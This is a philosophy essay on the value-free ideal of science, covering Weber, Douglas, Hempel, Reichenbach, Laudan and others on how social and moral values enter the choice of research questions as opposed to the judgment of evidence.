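# Values in the Choice of Research Questions under the Value-Free Ideal of Science

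## What the value-free ideal forbids and what it allows

The value-free ideal holds that scientists should not let social and moral values influence their judgment of how well evidence supports a scientific claim. Philosophers have argued over versions of it for hundreds of years, and most of those who now specialise in the subject reject it. Yet nearly all of its defenders and critics agree that social and moral values belong in the choice of what to investigate.

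Suppose a research funder can pay for only one study and must choose between a trial of a malaria drug and a trial of a baldness treatment. The funder picks the malaria trial because malaria kills children and baldness kills nobody. Hardly anyone would call that a corruption of science. When the trial is over, a scientist analyzing the results badly wants the drug to work, for the same reason that the funder chose the study. If she treats that wish as a reason to conclude that the drug works, she makes a serious mistake, because concern for children's lives is a good reason to choose the study but is not evidence about what it found. A colleague on a baldness trial would make the same mistake by letting the prospect of sales influence how they interpret the results.

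### The rule and the values it excludes

The value-free ideal holds that the judgments by which scientists evaluate and accept results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". This usual wording comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas's 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, and Elliott treats it as canonical in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025). Douglas drew it from twentieth-century debates in order to argue against it. The ideal is a rule for conduct, so examples of scientists breaking it do not refute it.

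Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, defend a version of the value-free ideal, first by pointing to the damage done when values take over scientific reasoning. Trofim Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics in the Soviet Union partly because a rival theory fitted Soviet principles better, with disastrous results for Soviet genetics and agricultural biology. They also argue that citizens should set the goals of public policy, and that a few experts could quietly usurp this role by building their own values into their findings. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, makes the same democratic argument and adds that people who rely on scientific findings in everyday life lose some of their autonomy if those findings depend on someone else's moral assumptions.

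The rule allows some kinds of values. Evidence rarely settles a scientific conclusion by logic alone, so scientists need standards for telling better inferences from worse ones. Philosophers call these standards epistemic values, because they are supposed to bear on truth or knowledge. The best-known list is Thomas Kuhn's, from 1977: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Non-epistemic values are standards of what is good or important in some other way, such as public health, justice, profit or religious duty. A scientist uses an epistemic value if she prefers one account of how the malaria drug works because it fits more of the measurements, and a non-epistemic value if she prefers it because it would please the health ministry.

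Philosophers dispute where the line between epistemic and non-epistemic values lies, and some doubt that there is one. Douglas, in *Values in Science* (2016), collects the main challenges. Phyllis Rooney found that cultural and religious values had influenced episodes in the history of physics where the stated reasons looked purely epistemic. Helen Longino argued that Kuhn's list was arbitrary and that a list including novelty and applicability would serve equally well. Simplicity is a doubtful guide to truth, since a simple theory is more likely to be true only if the part of the world it describes is simple. Daniel Steel tried to repair the distinction in 2010 by defining epistemic values as those that promote the attainment of truth. This draws a clear line in principle, but Elliott objects that scientists may not know which values promote truth in a given case until they know what the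 truth is. Menon and Stegenga accept that the boundary may be vague but still think the distinction is useful. The vagueness matters little for the funder's decision, because no one counts the number of children a disease kills as an epistemic consideration.

### Which stages of research the ideal covers

The ideal applies to some parts of research and not to others. It helps to divide a study into five stages.

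| Stage | In the malaria study | Room for social and moral values under the ideal? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Malaria or baldness? | Yes |
| Choosing methods | Is it fair to give sick patients a placebo? | Yes, as limits on harm to people, animals and the environment |
| Gathering data | Which patients recovered? | Disputed |
| Judging support | Do the results show that the drug works? | No |
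| Applying results | Should the health service buy the drug? | Yes |

Writers usually call the stages where values are permitted "external" and the stages protected from them "internal". Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, who also defend the ideal, count the choice of subject, the ethics of methods and the use of results as external, and the gathering, analysis and interpretation of data as internal. Menon and Stegenga protect only the step from evidence to conclusion. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, lists the kinds of data scientists collect among the things usually counted as external. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the choice of what data to collect and the recording of those data as one activity. In a malaria trial, deciding whether to count deaths or days in hospital is much like choosing a research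 question, unlike recording whether a particular patient died.

Menon and Stegenga also offer a test for whether values have influenced the part of science that the ideal protects. It applies to a conclusion that someone has drawn from evidence with the help of some value. If replacing that value with another that real people hold would lead to an incompatible conclusion from the same evidence, the inference contains what they call a bifurcation point, which scientists should try to remove. Conclusions that are different but compatible do not count. For example, two researchers with the same malaria data might report different things because one cares most about infants and the other about the economy. The first reports deaths under the age of five, and the second reports days of work lost. Both reports can be true, and Menon and Stegenga attribute the difference to the questions the researchers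 asked. There would be a bifurcation point if one researcher concluded that a drug works and the other, because of her values, denied that the data show this. This version of the ideal therefore allows values to guide the choice of questions by definition.

### The shared concession

Defenders and critics of the value-free ideal agree that values may guide the choice of research questions. Menon and Stegenga, who defend the ideal, write, "It is uncontroversial that values influence the choice of scientific research projects." Betz, another defender, makes the same point in reply to Philip Kitcher, a critic who argues that judgments about what is worth knowing run throughout inquiry. If these judgments only fix the detailed research questions, Betz answers, "their being non-epistemic doesn't undermine value freedom".

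The philosopher Carl Hempel's *Science and Human Values* (1960) gives the most careful statement of what the ideal allows and forbids. Hempel says that a scientist's choice of topic presumably depends on his preferences and on "the importance he attaches to the problems he proposes to investigate". Science therefore presupposes values in what he calls a "quasi-causal sense", meaning that values help explain why people study what they study. He denies that values lend any support to the results. Suppose a scientist argues that a belt of radiation surrounds the earth. She cites readings from instruments on rockets, the accepted theories she used to interpret them, and the judgment that it is good to ascertain the truth. Her colleagues would reject that judgment as irrelevant because it is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

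Critics of the ideal agree that it allows values to influence the choice of topic. Douglas writes that the shaping of what scientists explore "was, and remains, an uncontroversial way in which values influence science". She traces this view to precursors of the modern ideal such as Max Weber, who thought that values help scientists focus on what is significant. Elliott describes the ideal as giving values "a legitimate role in deciding what scientific hypotheses or theories to investigate". Douglas's claim that no philosopher of science ever contested the point is a little too strong. Brown, in *For Values in Science* (2024), attributes the view to "many though not all" defenders of the ideal, and Elliott names the physicist Percy Bridgman and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi as possible dissenters.

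These writers concede different things, however. Hempel reports a fact about motives, and Menon and Stegenga appear to do the same. Betz says that the influence does not harm the ideal, while Elliott says that the influence is legitimate. None of these views implies that values are *necessary* for choosing a question, and none of these passages argues that they are.

One reason for the silence may be that the point seemed too easy to be worth an argument. Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), lists the need to select among problems as one of the standard grounds for saying that scientists make value judgments. He argues for the same conclusion but finds this ground unsatisfactory, because opponents of values in science can answer that choosing a problem comes before the science starts. He wants a value judgment that they cannot place outside science.

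### Inductive risk

Rudner located value judgments in the decision to accept a hypothesis. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, after Hempel's name for the chance of error in accepting any claim on incomplete evidence. Douglas, who has done most to develop the argument, gives a medical example. If a disease is highly fatal and has no treatment, a lower threshold of evidence is often warranted before declaring that a new treatment works, whereas people can reasonably demand more evidence if the disease is mild. By that reasoning, a malaria drug might be accepted on evidence that would be insufficient for a baldness remedy. Douglas finds the same problem in the recording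 of data. Toxicologists examined liver slides from rats given dioxin, an environmental contaminant, for two years, and disagreed about which slides showed malignant changes. Each way of classifying a doubtful slide risked a different mistake. In her view, values may help to decide whether the evidence is sufficient but may never replace evidence. Betz replies that scientists need not declare a plain verdict. They can report a range of possibilities, or say what follows if one accepts a given chance of error, and leave the rest to policy makers. Brown answers that hedged statements can also be wrong, and that scientists who hedge enough to remove all risk of error have little left to report.

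Most of the debate over the ideal has been about this stage of research, which comes after the funder has chosen a question. A philosopher can take either side in the rat liver case without changing her view on whether to fund research on malaria or baldness.

### Several ideals under one name

People who argue about "value-free science" do not always mean the same thing by it. Elliott shows how many things they could mean by setting out nine questions that any version of the ideal has to answer, three for each word in its name:

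- **Values.** Which kinds should scientists exclude? What counts as a value at all: a standard for judging theories, a belief about what is desirable, a desirable thing, or any psychological cause of a decision? And whose values are at issue?
- **Free.** Which parts of research should values stay out of? What sort of influence is objectionable? Does the rule apply to what scientists believe, or also to what they accept for practical purposes?
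- **Ideal.** How far does it describe good science as well as prescribing it? Is it a state to reach, a pursuit, or a practical guideline? And in what circumstances does it hold?

What the ideal requires depends on whose values it excludes and on whether scientists must achieve value-free science or only pursue it. Elliott reads Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann (2016) as understanding the ideal to exclude only scientists' own personal values. On that reading, a scientist who set her standard of evidence by what malaria patients care about would comply with the ideal. She would violate it on Douglas's wording, which excludes social and ethical values no matter who holds them. Menon and Stegenga are willing to grant that value-free science is neither attainable nor desirable, but still hold that scientists should act as if it were the goal.

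Brown sees disagreements over how to specify a single value-free ideal, rather than many different ideals. He insists that social and ethical values either have a role in the internal stages of research or have none. This dispute does not need to be settled to discuss the choice of research questions, because Brown and Elliott agree that the usual version of the ideal does not cover that choice.

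From here on, I use "the value-free ideal" in Douglas's sense. Under this ideal, scientists should not use non-epistemic values, their own or anyone else's, as reasons when they judge how well evidence supports a claim, including whether the support is enough to accept it. If the definition left out acceptance, Douglas, the ideal's best-known critic, would count as one of its defenders. As Elliott points out, she keeps social and ethical values out of measuring the strength of the evidence and admits them only when someone has to decide whether it is sufficient.

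The concession leaves two questions open. The first is why choosing what to study should require non-epistemic values at all. Funders and scientists clearly do consult them, but perhaps a sufficiently disciplined funder could rank the malaria study against the baldness study on scientific promise alone. The second is whether the concession is as harmless to the ideal as its defenders assume. It is harmless if the choice of a question has no effect on how well the evidence supports the answer. Elliott thinks it does have an effect, and if he is right, the defenders have conceded more than they intended. He argues that scientists can only compare theories somebody has proposed, using data somebody has collected, and that values help determine both before the comparison begins.

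## Weber on value relevance and value freedom

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German economist and one of the founders of sociology, argued that scientists should keep their moral and political judgments out of their findings, but that they cannot choose what to study without values. Hempel and the later defenders of the value-free ideal mostly just observe that values influence the choice of topic, whereas Weber tries to explain why scientists need values to make that choice.

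Weber's *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904) set out the policy of a journal that he and two colleagues had taken over. The journal's regular contributors wanted to improve the lives of workers, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether they could produce science. Weber answered that social scientists usually notice a problem because some situation seems to threaten something they value, but that they can still establish facts about it that their opponents would have to accept.

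### Why the facts do not choose the question

The argument has four steps:

1. Reality is inexhaustible. Even a single sale has endlessly many features and endlessly many causes.
2. A finite mind can study only part of reality, so it must treat that part as "worthy of being known".
3. Neither the facts themselves nor the laws that govern them show which part that is.
4. People therefore select it by relating it to their values.

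A historian describing the sale of a sack of wheat in a medieval market would probably record the price and the date, but she could also record the weather, the seller's accent and the position of every grain in the sack. Weber says that a researcher who really began with no view of what mattered would produce only a chaos of judgments about countless particular events. An event's causes are no easier to list than its features, and Weber writes that "there is nothing in the things themselves to set some of them apart".

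Many of Weber's contemporaries thought that scientists could use laws to select what to study, keeping whatever recurs regularly and leaving out the rest as accident. They often took astronomy as their model, but Weber pointed out that the laws of mechanics explain the present arrangement of the planets only with the help of an earlier arrangement, which is just as particular. He also argued that even if psychologists discovered every law of human behavior, historians of capitalism would find those laws about as useful as a biologist finds a textbook of organic chemistry. Historians would need the laws, but could not deduce from them how capitalism developed or why anyone should care.

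His main objection is that laws describe what many cases have in common, while people often want to know what makes one case different. Buying and selling had the same general features in antiquity as in Weber's own time. He was interested in how exchange had become the basis of a whole modern society, which a general theory of exchange cannot explain because it applies equally well to ancient Rome. Historians still need laws to work out what caused what, but the laws do not determine which questions they ask.

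For Weber, it is therefore values that guide social scientists' choice of what to study. "The concept of culture is a value-concept," he writes, meaning that "culture" is the part of the endless course of events that people find significant. Specialists who believe that their subject matter came from the facts have forgotten the values that led them to it. Because those values change, the questions change too, and the social sciences will never have a final list of problems.

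The last step is the weakest. Weber rules out laws and concludes that values must determine the selection, but a historian might also pick a topic because it puzzles her or because an archive has just opened. Whether this is a serious gap depends on what it means to relate something to values. Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi (2025), in *The Role of Values in the Selection and Formulation of Scientific Problems*, reconstruct Weber's account and find that he was inconsistent about how values differ from interests. In some places he keeps them apart. In an early note he says that the idea of a relation to values, once refined, amounts to the sense that something is "worth knowing about". Elsewhere he says that values shape people's interests. If values and interests are the same thing, Weber's conclusion is secure but means little more than that people study what they think is worth studying.

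Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi prefer the view that values shape interests, and they support it with an example from the sociologist Julien Freund. A historian who is asked why she studies the French Revolution will probably say that it is interesting or important. If she is then asked what it is important for, she will have to mention something she values. The example is convincing when the historian answers "important", but if she says that the Revolution simply fascinates her, she has not obviously appealed to anything beyond her own curiosity. Weber's argument therefore shows that facts and laws alone do not determine which topic to study, but it does not yet show that moral, social or political values must do so.

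### Relating something to values without judging it

Weber returned to the subject in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), where he says that social scientists select their problems by the "value-relevance" of what they study but must solve them "non-evaluatively". This rule depends on a distinction between value relevance and value judgment. Something has value relevance if its connection with human values makes it worth studying. A value judgment is a claim that the thing is good or bad, or in Weber's words "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory".

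Suppose one historian believes capitalism rescued millions of people from poverty, and another believes it ruined communities and degraded work. They make opposite value judgments, but both think capitalism transformed things people care about, so both find its origins worth studying. They might both ask whether Protestant teaching about hard work helped capitalism spread. To answer, they would compare regions, read sermons and examine merchants' accounts, and neither could cite her opinion of capitalism as evidence. A third historian, who thinks capitalism made no difference to anything that matters, would not bother with the question. Weber's own example is prostitution, which he says is a cultural phenomenon just as much as religion or money, because scholars do not have to approve of something to find it significant.

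He also describes a real example of such research. Many peoples developed folk music with several voices, but it became harmonic music only in Europe. Why this happened only there is a central question for a modern European historian because she cares about the music that resulted. She answers it by studying the invention of musical notation, musicians' instruments, the work of medieval monks and the kind of rooms in which northern Europeans later kept their pianos. None of this requires her to say that European music is better than any other.

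Weber tests an answer to a research question by asking whether someone who does not share the researcher's values would have to accept it. He imagines a Chinese reader who has no feeling for European moral ideals and may well reject them. A correct proof in social science must still convince that reader, or at least aim to. Later philosophers drew a similar line between discovering an idea and justifying it.

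Value freedom, as Weber called his rule, therefore does not require scholars to be indifferent. Contributors to his journal could argue for their ideals as long as they made clear where the science stopped and the argument for a policy began. He also thought that unusual values could help a scholar find good problems. One eminent jurist wanted to keep anarchists from teaching law because they deny that law is valid. Weber replied that an anarchist could be an excellent legal scholar, since he would notice problems in assumptions that everyone else took for granted. Most social scientists now reject value neutrality, but Hammersley (2017) argues that they do so largely because of misconceptions and that Weber's position is mostly sound.

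### What Weber took from Rickert

Weber took the idea of value relevance from the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, who had been his colleague at Freiburg. In the preface to his 1904 essay, he says that everything important in it depends on the work of recent logicians, particularly Rickert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) explains the problem Rickert was trying to solve. The philosopher Wilhelm Windelband had distinguished sciences that look for general laws from those that study unique things, such as a particular revolution, which raised the question of how a historian picks out one unique event from all the others. Rickert answered that she relates it to values, and he insisted that this was different from making a value judgment about it. Weber adopted that distinction too.

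Weber disagreed with Rickert about where the values that guide a historian's selection come from. Rickert wanted both the selection and the findings to be objective, so he assumed that every culture has some values that all its members accept, and that unbiased historians would agree on what those values are. Eventually he also had to assume that some values are valid everywhere and always, much as natural scientists assume that the laws of nature are. Weber did not think historians were entitled to this assumption. He held that the values guiding selection are subjective and that each person ranks the significance of events differently.

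The disagreement between Rickert and Weber changes what it means to choose a bad topic. Rickert could say that a historian who studied something trivial had made an error, because she had missed values that her whole culture recognizes, whereas Weber could say only that the topic was trivial in light of his own values or those of his age. Weber thought objectivity applied to the answers, not to the choice of questions. The value-free ideal requires only that the answers be objective, but this position leaves Weber with no scientific grounds for criticizing anyone's research agenda.

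Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi trace this break to Friedrich Nietzsche, who held that people always see the world from some perspective and that no perspective has final authority. They think Nietzsche's influence explains why Weber added a further step, which he called value interpretation, in which a scholar works out the different values to which a subject could be related, including values she does not hold. The link to Nietzsche is plausible, though in his preface Weber credits Windelband, Georg Simmel and Rickert and does not mention Nietzsche.

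Their other proposal is harder to reconcile with Weber. To show that it is rational to let values select problems, they compare Weber's values to Immanuel Kant's ideas of reason, which give experience a direction without being drawn from it. They argue that it is rational to put research on student suicides ahead of research on odd styles of beard, because it is rational to value human life. The ranking is sensible, but Weber denied that any rational or empirical procedure in science could settle a conflict between ultimate values. Using reason to rank topics for everyone would bring back the universal values that he had refused to take from Rickert.

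### What science can do for a dispute about values

Weber thought that science had a good deal to offer people who disagree about values, even if it cannot settle which values are right. His example is a dispute over syndicalism, a revolutionary movement of trade unionists who hoped to overthrow capitalism through strikes.

An analyst can begin by clarifying what the syndicalist ultimately wants, since people are often wrong about their own values as well as their opponents'. Perhaps he wants higher wages, or perhaps he wants to stay true to his convictions whatever happens. The analyst can then work out what each commitment implies. If he cares about wages, a strike that is bound to fail is a mistake, but if he cares about staying true to his convictions, it may not be. Next, she can investigate the likely consequences. She may find that no available means would achieve his goal, or that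 a general strike would provoke a backlash and leave workers weaker. She may also show that his plan conflicts with a value he had overlooked, such as sparing workers' families from hunger.

Weber adds that such discussions can give scientists new problems to investigate. Two people arguing over whether a strike is justified may discover that they disagree about what earlier strikes achieved, a question historians can study. Clarifying people's values can therefore improve a research agenda, even though it does not prove the agenda is right.

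The analyst cannot tell the syndicalist whether to remain one. If she shows him that his strike will fail, and he replies that he never acted for the sake of success, she has no further evidence to offer. Evidence also cannot settle how far a good end excuses bad means, how much weight to give unwanted side effects, or what to do when two ends conflict. Weber thought the same was true of questions about justice. Some people think society should give the talented greater opportunities, while others think it should stop them from profiting from a gift they did nothing to earn, and no observation can decide between these views. He also denied that science favors compromise, because a position halfway between those of two parties is no truer than either.

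The funder choosing between malaria and baldness research is in the same position. Researchers can estimate how many lives a malaria drug might save, what the trial would cost and which other projects would lose funding. They can also point out that a funder who claims to value all lives equally has been neglecting diseases of the poor. They cannot show by scientific means that saving children matters more than curing baldness, even though nearly everyone finds this obvious.

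### Whether the argument covers natural science

Weber wrote about what he called the cultural sciences, such as history, economics and sociology. Some of his argument also applies to the natural sciences, because a physicist too has a finite mind and an inexhaustible world to study. But Weber thought laws play a different role in the two kinds of science. In the exact natural sciences, he held, a law is more valuable the more widely it holds, so a physicist can judge a result partly by its generality. A historian can't judge results this way, because the most general laws tell her least about the particular events she wants to understand.

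Weber's own examples make this boundary look less firm. He admits that astronomers are interested in particular arrangements of bodies and use general laws to explain them. He also says that clinical medicine works from a fixed value, the health of the patient. On his account, the malaria trial is therefore natural science that depends on a value.

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to the boundary in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He considered a social scientist who values the free market and studies the activities that sustain it, and compared him with a physiologist who studies how the human body keeps a constant temperature. Each has picked the processes that interest him and ignored others. Nagel saw no reason why this should cast more doubt on the social scientist's handling of evidence than on the physiologist's. He concluded that all scientists choose problems according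 to their interests, and that this does not stop any of them from being objective.

Weber had already said that the choice of a subject does not make the findings subjective, and Nagel agrees. Nagel's reply rejects the idea that selection by values sets the social sciences apart, but this makes Weber's argument broader and arguably stronger. However, Nagel speaks of the scientist's interests, and a physiologist may simply want to know how the body works. Extending the argument to natural science therefore does not show that choosing questions there requires anything more than curiosity.

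Weber made a broader claim in the lecture *Science as a Vocation*, which Tribe (2018) dates to 1917 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to 1919. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Max Weber says…*, he says that all scientific work presupposes that its results are "worth being known", and that this "cannot be proved by scientific means". For example, an experiment that shows a drug lowers fevers cannot show that anyone ought to want to know this. In the 1904 essay, he also says that belief in the value of scientific truth is a product of particular cultures, and that science has nothing to offer people who do not share it.

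This claim applies to physics as well as history, but it concerns whether knowledge is worth having at all. Someone can accept that it is and still have no idea what to study, since even a complete count of the pebbles on a beach would be knowledge. Choosing a question requires a further reason to prefer one piece of knowledge to another, and the lecture's claim leaves open what kind of reason that must be.

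### Whether relating can be kept apart from valuing

Weber's critics objected that choosing a subject already involves an evaluation. He listed this among the objections that missed his point, because he was asking researchers only to keep their findings separate from their opinions of what they found. His reply answers the charge that value freedom is impossible, but it does not show that scholars can choose a subject without valuing anything.

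His own definition suggests that they cannot. He defines value judgments as evaluations of things "subject to our influence", which certainly include research projects. A historian who decides to spend five years studying the origins of capitalism has judged that this is a good use of her time, even if she has not judged capitalism itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reads Weber as holding that a researcher's subjective value judgment affects her choice of subject. Weber comes close to saying so himself when he discusses art history. He says that nobody can do empirical research on works of art without the capacity to evaluate them, although he thinks that this makes no difference to the logic of the research.

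The distinction is still useful, because opposite judgments can lead to the same question. A doctor who wants to eradicate malaria and a general who wants to use it as a weapon both have reason to study how mosquitoes transmit it. Their evidence would be the same, and neither's purpose would count for or against the result. But the more specific the question, the more it reveals about what the researcher wants. The doctor will then ask how to interrupt transmission, and the general how to increase it. Similarly, an admirer of capitalism is more likely to study inventors, and a critic to study peasants who lost their land.

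Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi illustrate this with killings within families. A sociologist worried about the decline of the family would collect data on affection and respect between relatives, while one concerned with social deprivation would look at poverty and addiction. Others would examine political upheaval, religious observance or the mental health of the killers. A feminist researcher might reject the term "domestic homicide" and study "femicide", which changes the set of deaths under investigation. The example is invented, so it does not show how often sociologists work this way, but it shows how values can affect the wording of a question as well as the choice of topic.

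Weber can allow all of these studies, since he thought that every analysis of social life was one-sided, and that this was harmless as long as nobody mistook one side for the whole. Poverty and mental illness may both contribute to the same killing. A researcher who chose to look only at poverty makes a mistake by announcing that poverty is the real cause. Weber accused crude followers of Marx of this mistake. They had good reasons for studying economic causes, but then treated every other cause as an accident because it was not the kind they had set out to find.

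## Discovery, pursuit and justification: where choosing a question belongs

Weber's distinction between choosing a subject and establishing findings about it resembles a later one in the philosophy of science, between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Many philosophers used "discovery" loosely, for everything that happens before a test, including the choice of research questions. But choosing a question is not much like either having an idea or testing one.

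### What Reichenbach meant

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) to settle which part of a scientist's thinking philosophers should study. Scientists reach their ideas through hunches, false starts and loose associations, which Reichenbach left to psychologists. Philosophers were to study a tidied version of the same thinking, which he called a rational reconstruction. For example, a psychologist might ask whether the clocks at railway stations helped Einstein think about time, while a philosopher would write out the steps of his argument for relativity, including any he left unstated.

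Aufrecht (2018) points out in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* that the reconstruction has to keep the scientist's mistakes. If Einstein had drawn an invalid inference, the philosopher would have to include it. Judging whether the argument is good is a separate job, which Reichenbach called the critical task. Aufrecht concludes that Reichenbach's context of justification is mainly a description of an argument, prepared so that someone can judge it. On her reading, the contexts of discovery and justification both concern how scientists arrived at a hypothesis or a conclusion, not why they were working on that subject or why anyone paid them to.

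Reichenbach came closer to the choice of questions in discussing what he called the advisory task. He admitted that some decisions in science "are not governed by the idea of truth", such as whether to measure in metric or imperial units. A philosopher can recommend the metric system as more convenient, but cannot demand agreement as she could for a proven statement. Better still, she can list the possible decisions, work out what each commits the scientist to, and let him choose. Weber's analyst does much the same for the syndicalist.

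Choosing to study malaria rather than baldness is also a decision that is neither true nor false. But Reichenbach's examples of such decisions are units, definitions and geometries, and he does not seem to have had research agendas in mind. Aufrecht argues that he placed the advisory task outside both contexts. If she is right, the advisory task, which is the part of his scheme that best fits the choice of a question, does not belong to "discovery".

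### How "discovery" came to include the choice of question

The word "discovery" was already ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes how William Whewell used it in 1840 for three things: the "happy thought" that starts an inquiry, the work of fitting the facts together under that thought, and the verification of the result. Most later writers excluded verification from discovery but disagreed about whether to include the work of fitting the facts together.

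After Reichenbach, the distinction acquired many more meanings. Aufrecht's 2010 dissertation, *Values in Science*, reports that the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene found seven versions of it in the literature. In one version, discovery is whatever happens before justification. In another, it consists of factors external to science. The choice of a question would count as discovery in both, without any argument that it resembles having an idea, because it comes before testing and often depends on what people outside science want.

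Aufrecht's examples show how broadly philosophers had come to use the term "discovery". One is the physicist Henri Becquerel, who discovered radioactivity by accident after leaving a piece of uranium in a drawer. Another is Lysenko, who set out to grow wheat in new ways because he wanted to feed the masses, so his case is partly about why someone took up a problem. Philosophers could discuss both under "discovery" because they were asking whether the origin of an idea affects its validity. Aufrecht says that one of the main uses of the distinction between discovery and justification today is to keep values out of justification. For that purpose, it hardly matters what else "discovery" includes.

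In *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, Larry Laudan claimed that Reichenbach had been just as indiscriminate, keeping in the context of justification only what bears on whether a hypothesis is true and leaving everything else to psychologists and anthropologists. That reading is hard to reconcile with the advisory task, which gives philosophers some decisions that have nothing to do with truth. It better describes how later philosophers used the distinction. Many of them also thought that new ideas come from leaps of insight that nobody can assess by rules. Anyone who accepted that, and counted the choice of a question as discovery, would have to conclude that a research agenda cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.

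### Five years on one question

Suppose a parasitologist decides to spend five years finding out why some children who repeatedly catch malaria never become seriously ill. The question may have occurred to her in an instant, but the decision takes several months. She compares the project with two others, asks hospitals whether they will share blood samples, and tries to find out whether another laboratory is about to publish the answer. One colleague tells her she will not find enough children to study. Another says the answer would not help anyone treat the disease. She might drop the project because of these objections, so her decision is responsive to reasons in a way that a flash of insight is not.

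Suppose there are two likely answers. The children may have inherited a trait that protects their blood cells, or they may have developed antibodies from earlier infections. The parasitologist has good reasons to take up the question: malaria kills children, the samples are available and nobody else is working on it. Like the funder's reasons for the malaria trial, these reasons are not evidence for either answer, since they would be just as good whichever one were true.

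Grant reviewers routinely criticize questions in this way. The US National Institutes of Health has asked them whether a project addresses "an important problem or a critical barrier to progress in the field", according to the ASHFoundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for applicants to a charity that funds speech and hearing research. A reviewer who answers no has given a reason against the project without predicting what it would find.

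Even the more rational version of discovery that the philosopher N. R. Hanson proposed in the 1950s does not include the choice of question. Hanson argued that scientists' reasons for suggesting a hypothesis differ from their reasons for accepting it. But a reason for suggesting the antibody hypothesis still favors one answer over another, while the parasitologist's reasons for taking up her question favor neither.

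### Laudan's context of pursuit

Laudan added a third category in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), in response to a puzzle raised by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. New theories have usually passed fewer tests than the established theories they compete with. If scientists should use only the best-supported theory, it seems irrational for anyone to develop a new one, and science could never replace old theories with better ones.

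Laudan's solution was to separate accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it "as if it were true", for example by relying on it to decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to volunteers. They pursue a theory when they work on it, which they can do without believing it. He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, giving important problems more weight, and may pursue the one that is solving problems fastest. Suppose an old theory has solved two hundred problems and solves two more each year, while a new one has solved twenty and solves eight more each year. A scientist could reasonably rely on the old theory while working on the new one.

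Scientists even pursue ideas they know to be false. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, mention Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation, which grossly distorts real societies. Researchers study it anyway because they expect to learn from it.

The distinction has lasted better than the standard Laudan proposed for pursuit. Duerr and Fischer point out that general relativity made rapid progress for about a decade after 1915 and then stagnated until the 1950s. By Laudan's standard, it was not worth pursuing while it stagnated, but a theory may progress slowly just because few people are working on it. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, adds that the standard is little help in choosing between new theories, because Laudan does not explain how to measure the rate of progress or how to weigh one problem against another. Weighing problems would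 also require the judgments Kitcher emphasizes about what is worth knowing.

Laudan was writing about theories and the broader traditions they belong to, such as Darwinism. The parasitologist has chosen a question but has no theory yet. Her decision still counts as pursuit, because she is committing time and money before she knows whether she will succeed, and she need not believe anything about the answer. Several later philosophers have extended pursuit to questions for this reason. Fischer extends it to experiments and the machines that carry them out.

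### What makes something worth pursuing

Duerr and Fischer treat pursuit as an investment, following Charles Peirce's idea that research has an economy. In their view, scientists should compare an idea's expected gains with its costs. The gains are theoretical virtues that the idea may turn out to have, such as accuracy, explanatory power, and the ability to connect phenomena that seemed unrelated. The main cost is mental effort, which is lower when an idea is simple or resembles something scientists already understand. The costs also include the virtues that neglected ideas might have had, since pursuing one idea leaves less time for others.

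No formula combines these gains and drawbacks. Each evaluator ranks the virtues by importance and checks her ranking against theories she regards as outstanding successes. If her ranking implies that general relativity was a poor idea, she should revise it or explain why she still admires the theory. Duerr and Fischer expect competent evaluators to end up with similar rankings, but they accept that two of them could rationally disagree.

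In this account, non-epistemic values are neither benefits nor costs. Duerr and Fischer imagine an ideal scientist who has no aims apart from those of science, so neither the lives an idea might save nor the money it takes from hospitals affects its evaluation. The only moral requirements are that the evaluator be honest and impartial. They call this an idealization and say that a realistic model of a funder's decision would need many other factors. They also confine the account to ideas such as theories, hypotheses and models, and explicitly leave questions aside. The account therefore does not show that a funder could choose between malaria and baldness without consulting social or moral values.

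Some of the virtues scientists look for in a theory may not be strictly epistemic. Laudan argued that scientists want theories with wide scope, but that scope is no sign of truth. A theory about all gases implies a claim about the gas in one jar. That claim has almost no scope, but it must be at least as probable as the theory because it is true whenever the theory is. If scientists prefer the theory, they must want something besides truth. Laudan called such standards cognitive values, to separate them from epistemic ones. They are not moral or political values, so a scientist who chooses an idea for its scope wants something besides truth but is not weighing anyone's welfare.

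DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, start from how people criticize scientific pursuits. They define pursuit as allocating resources to develop scientific tools and ideas. They hold that norms for asking and answering questions govern pursuit, and that people can criticize a pursuit that breaks one of them. Fischer summarizes these norms as obligations and prohibitions that depend on a question's good and bad features and on the scientists' capabilities. The colleague who warned the parasitologist that she would not find enough children was making a criticism about capability.

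In an account of this kind, moral values would most naturally enter as constraints. Suppose a general wants to know how to make malaria spread faster. A prohibition rules this question out however much biologists might learn from it. If the harm were only weighed against the benefits, a large enough theoretical gain could outweigh it. Obligations and prohibitions are less useful for choosing between projects that are all permissible. Duerr and Fischer object that DiMarco and Khalifa do not explain how to weigh one norm against another, or what to do when several good projects compete for the same money. For example, the malaria and baldness trials may both be permissible, but the funder still has to pick one.

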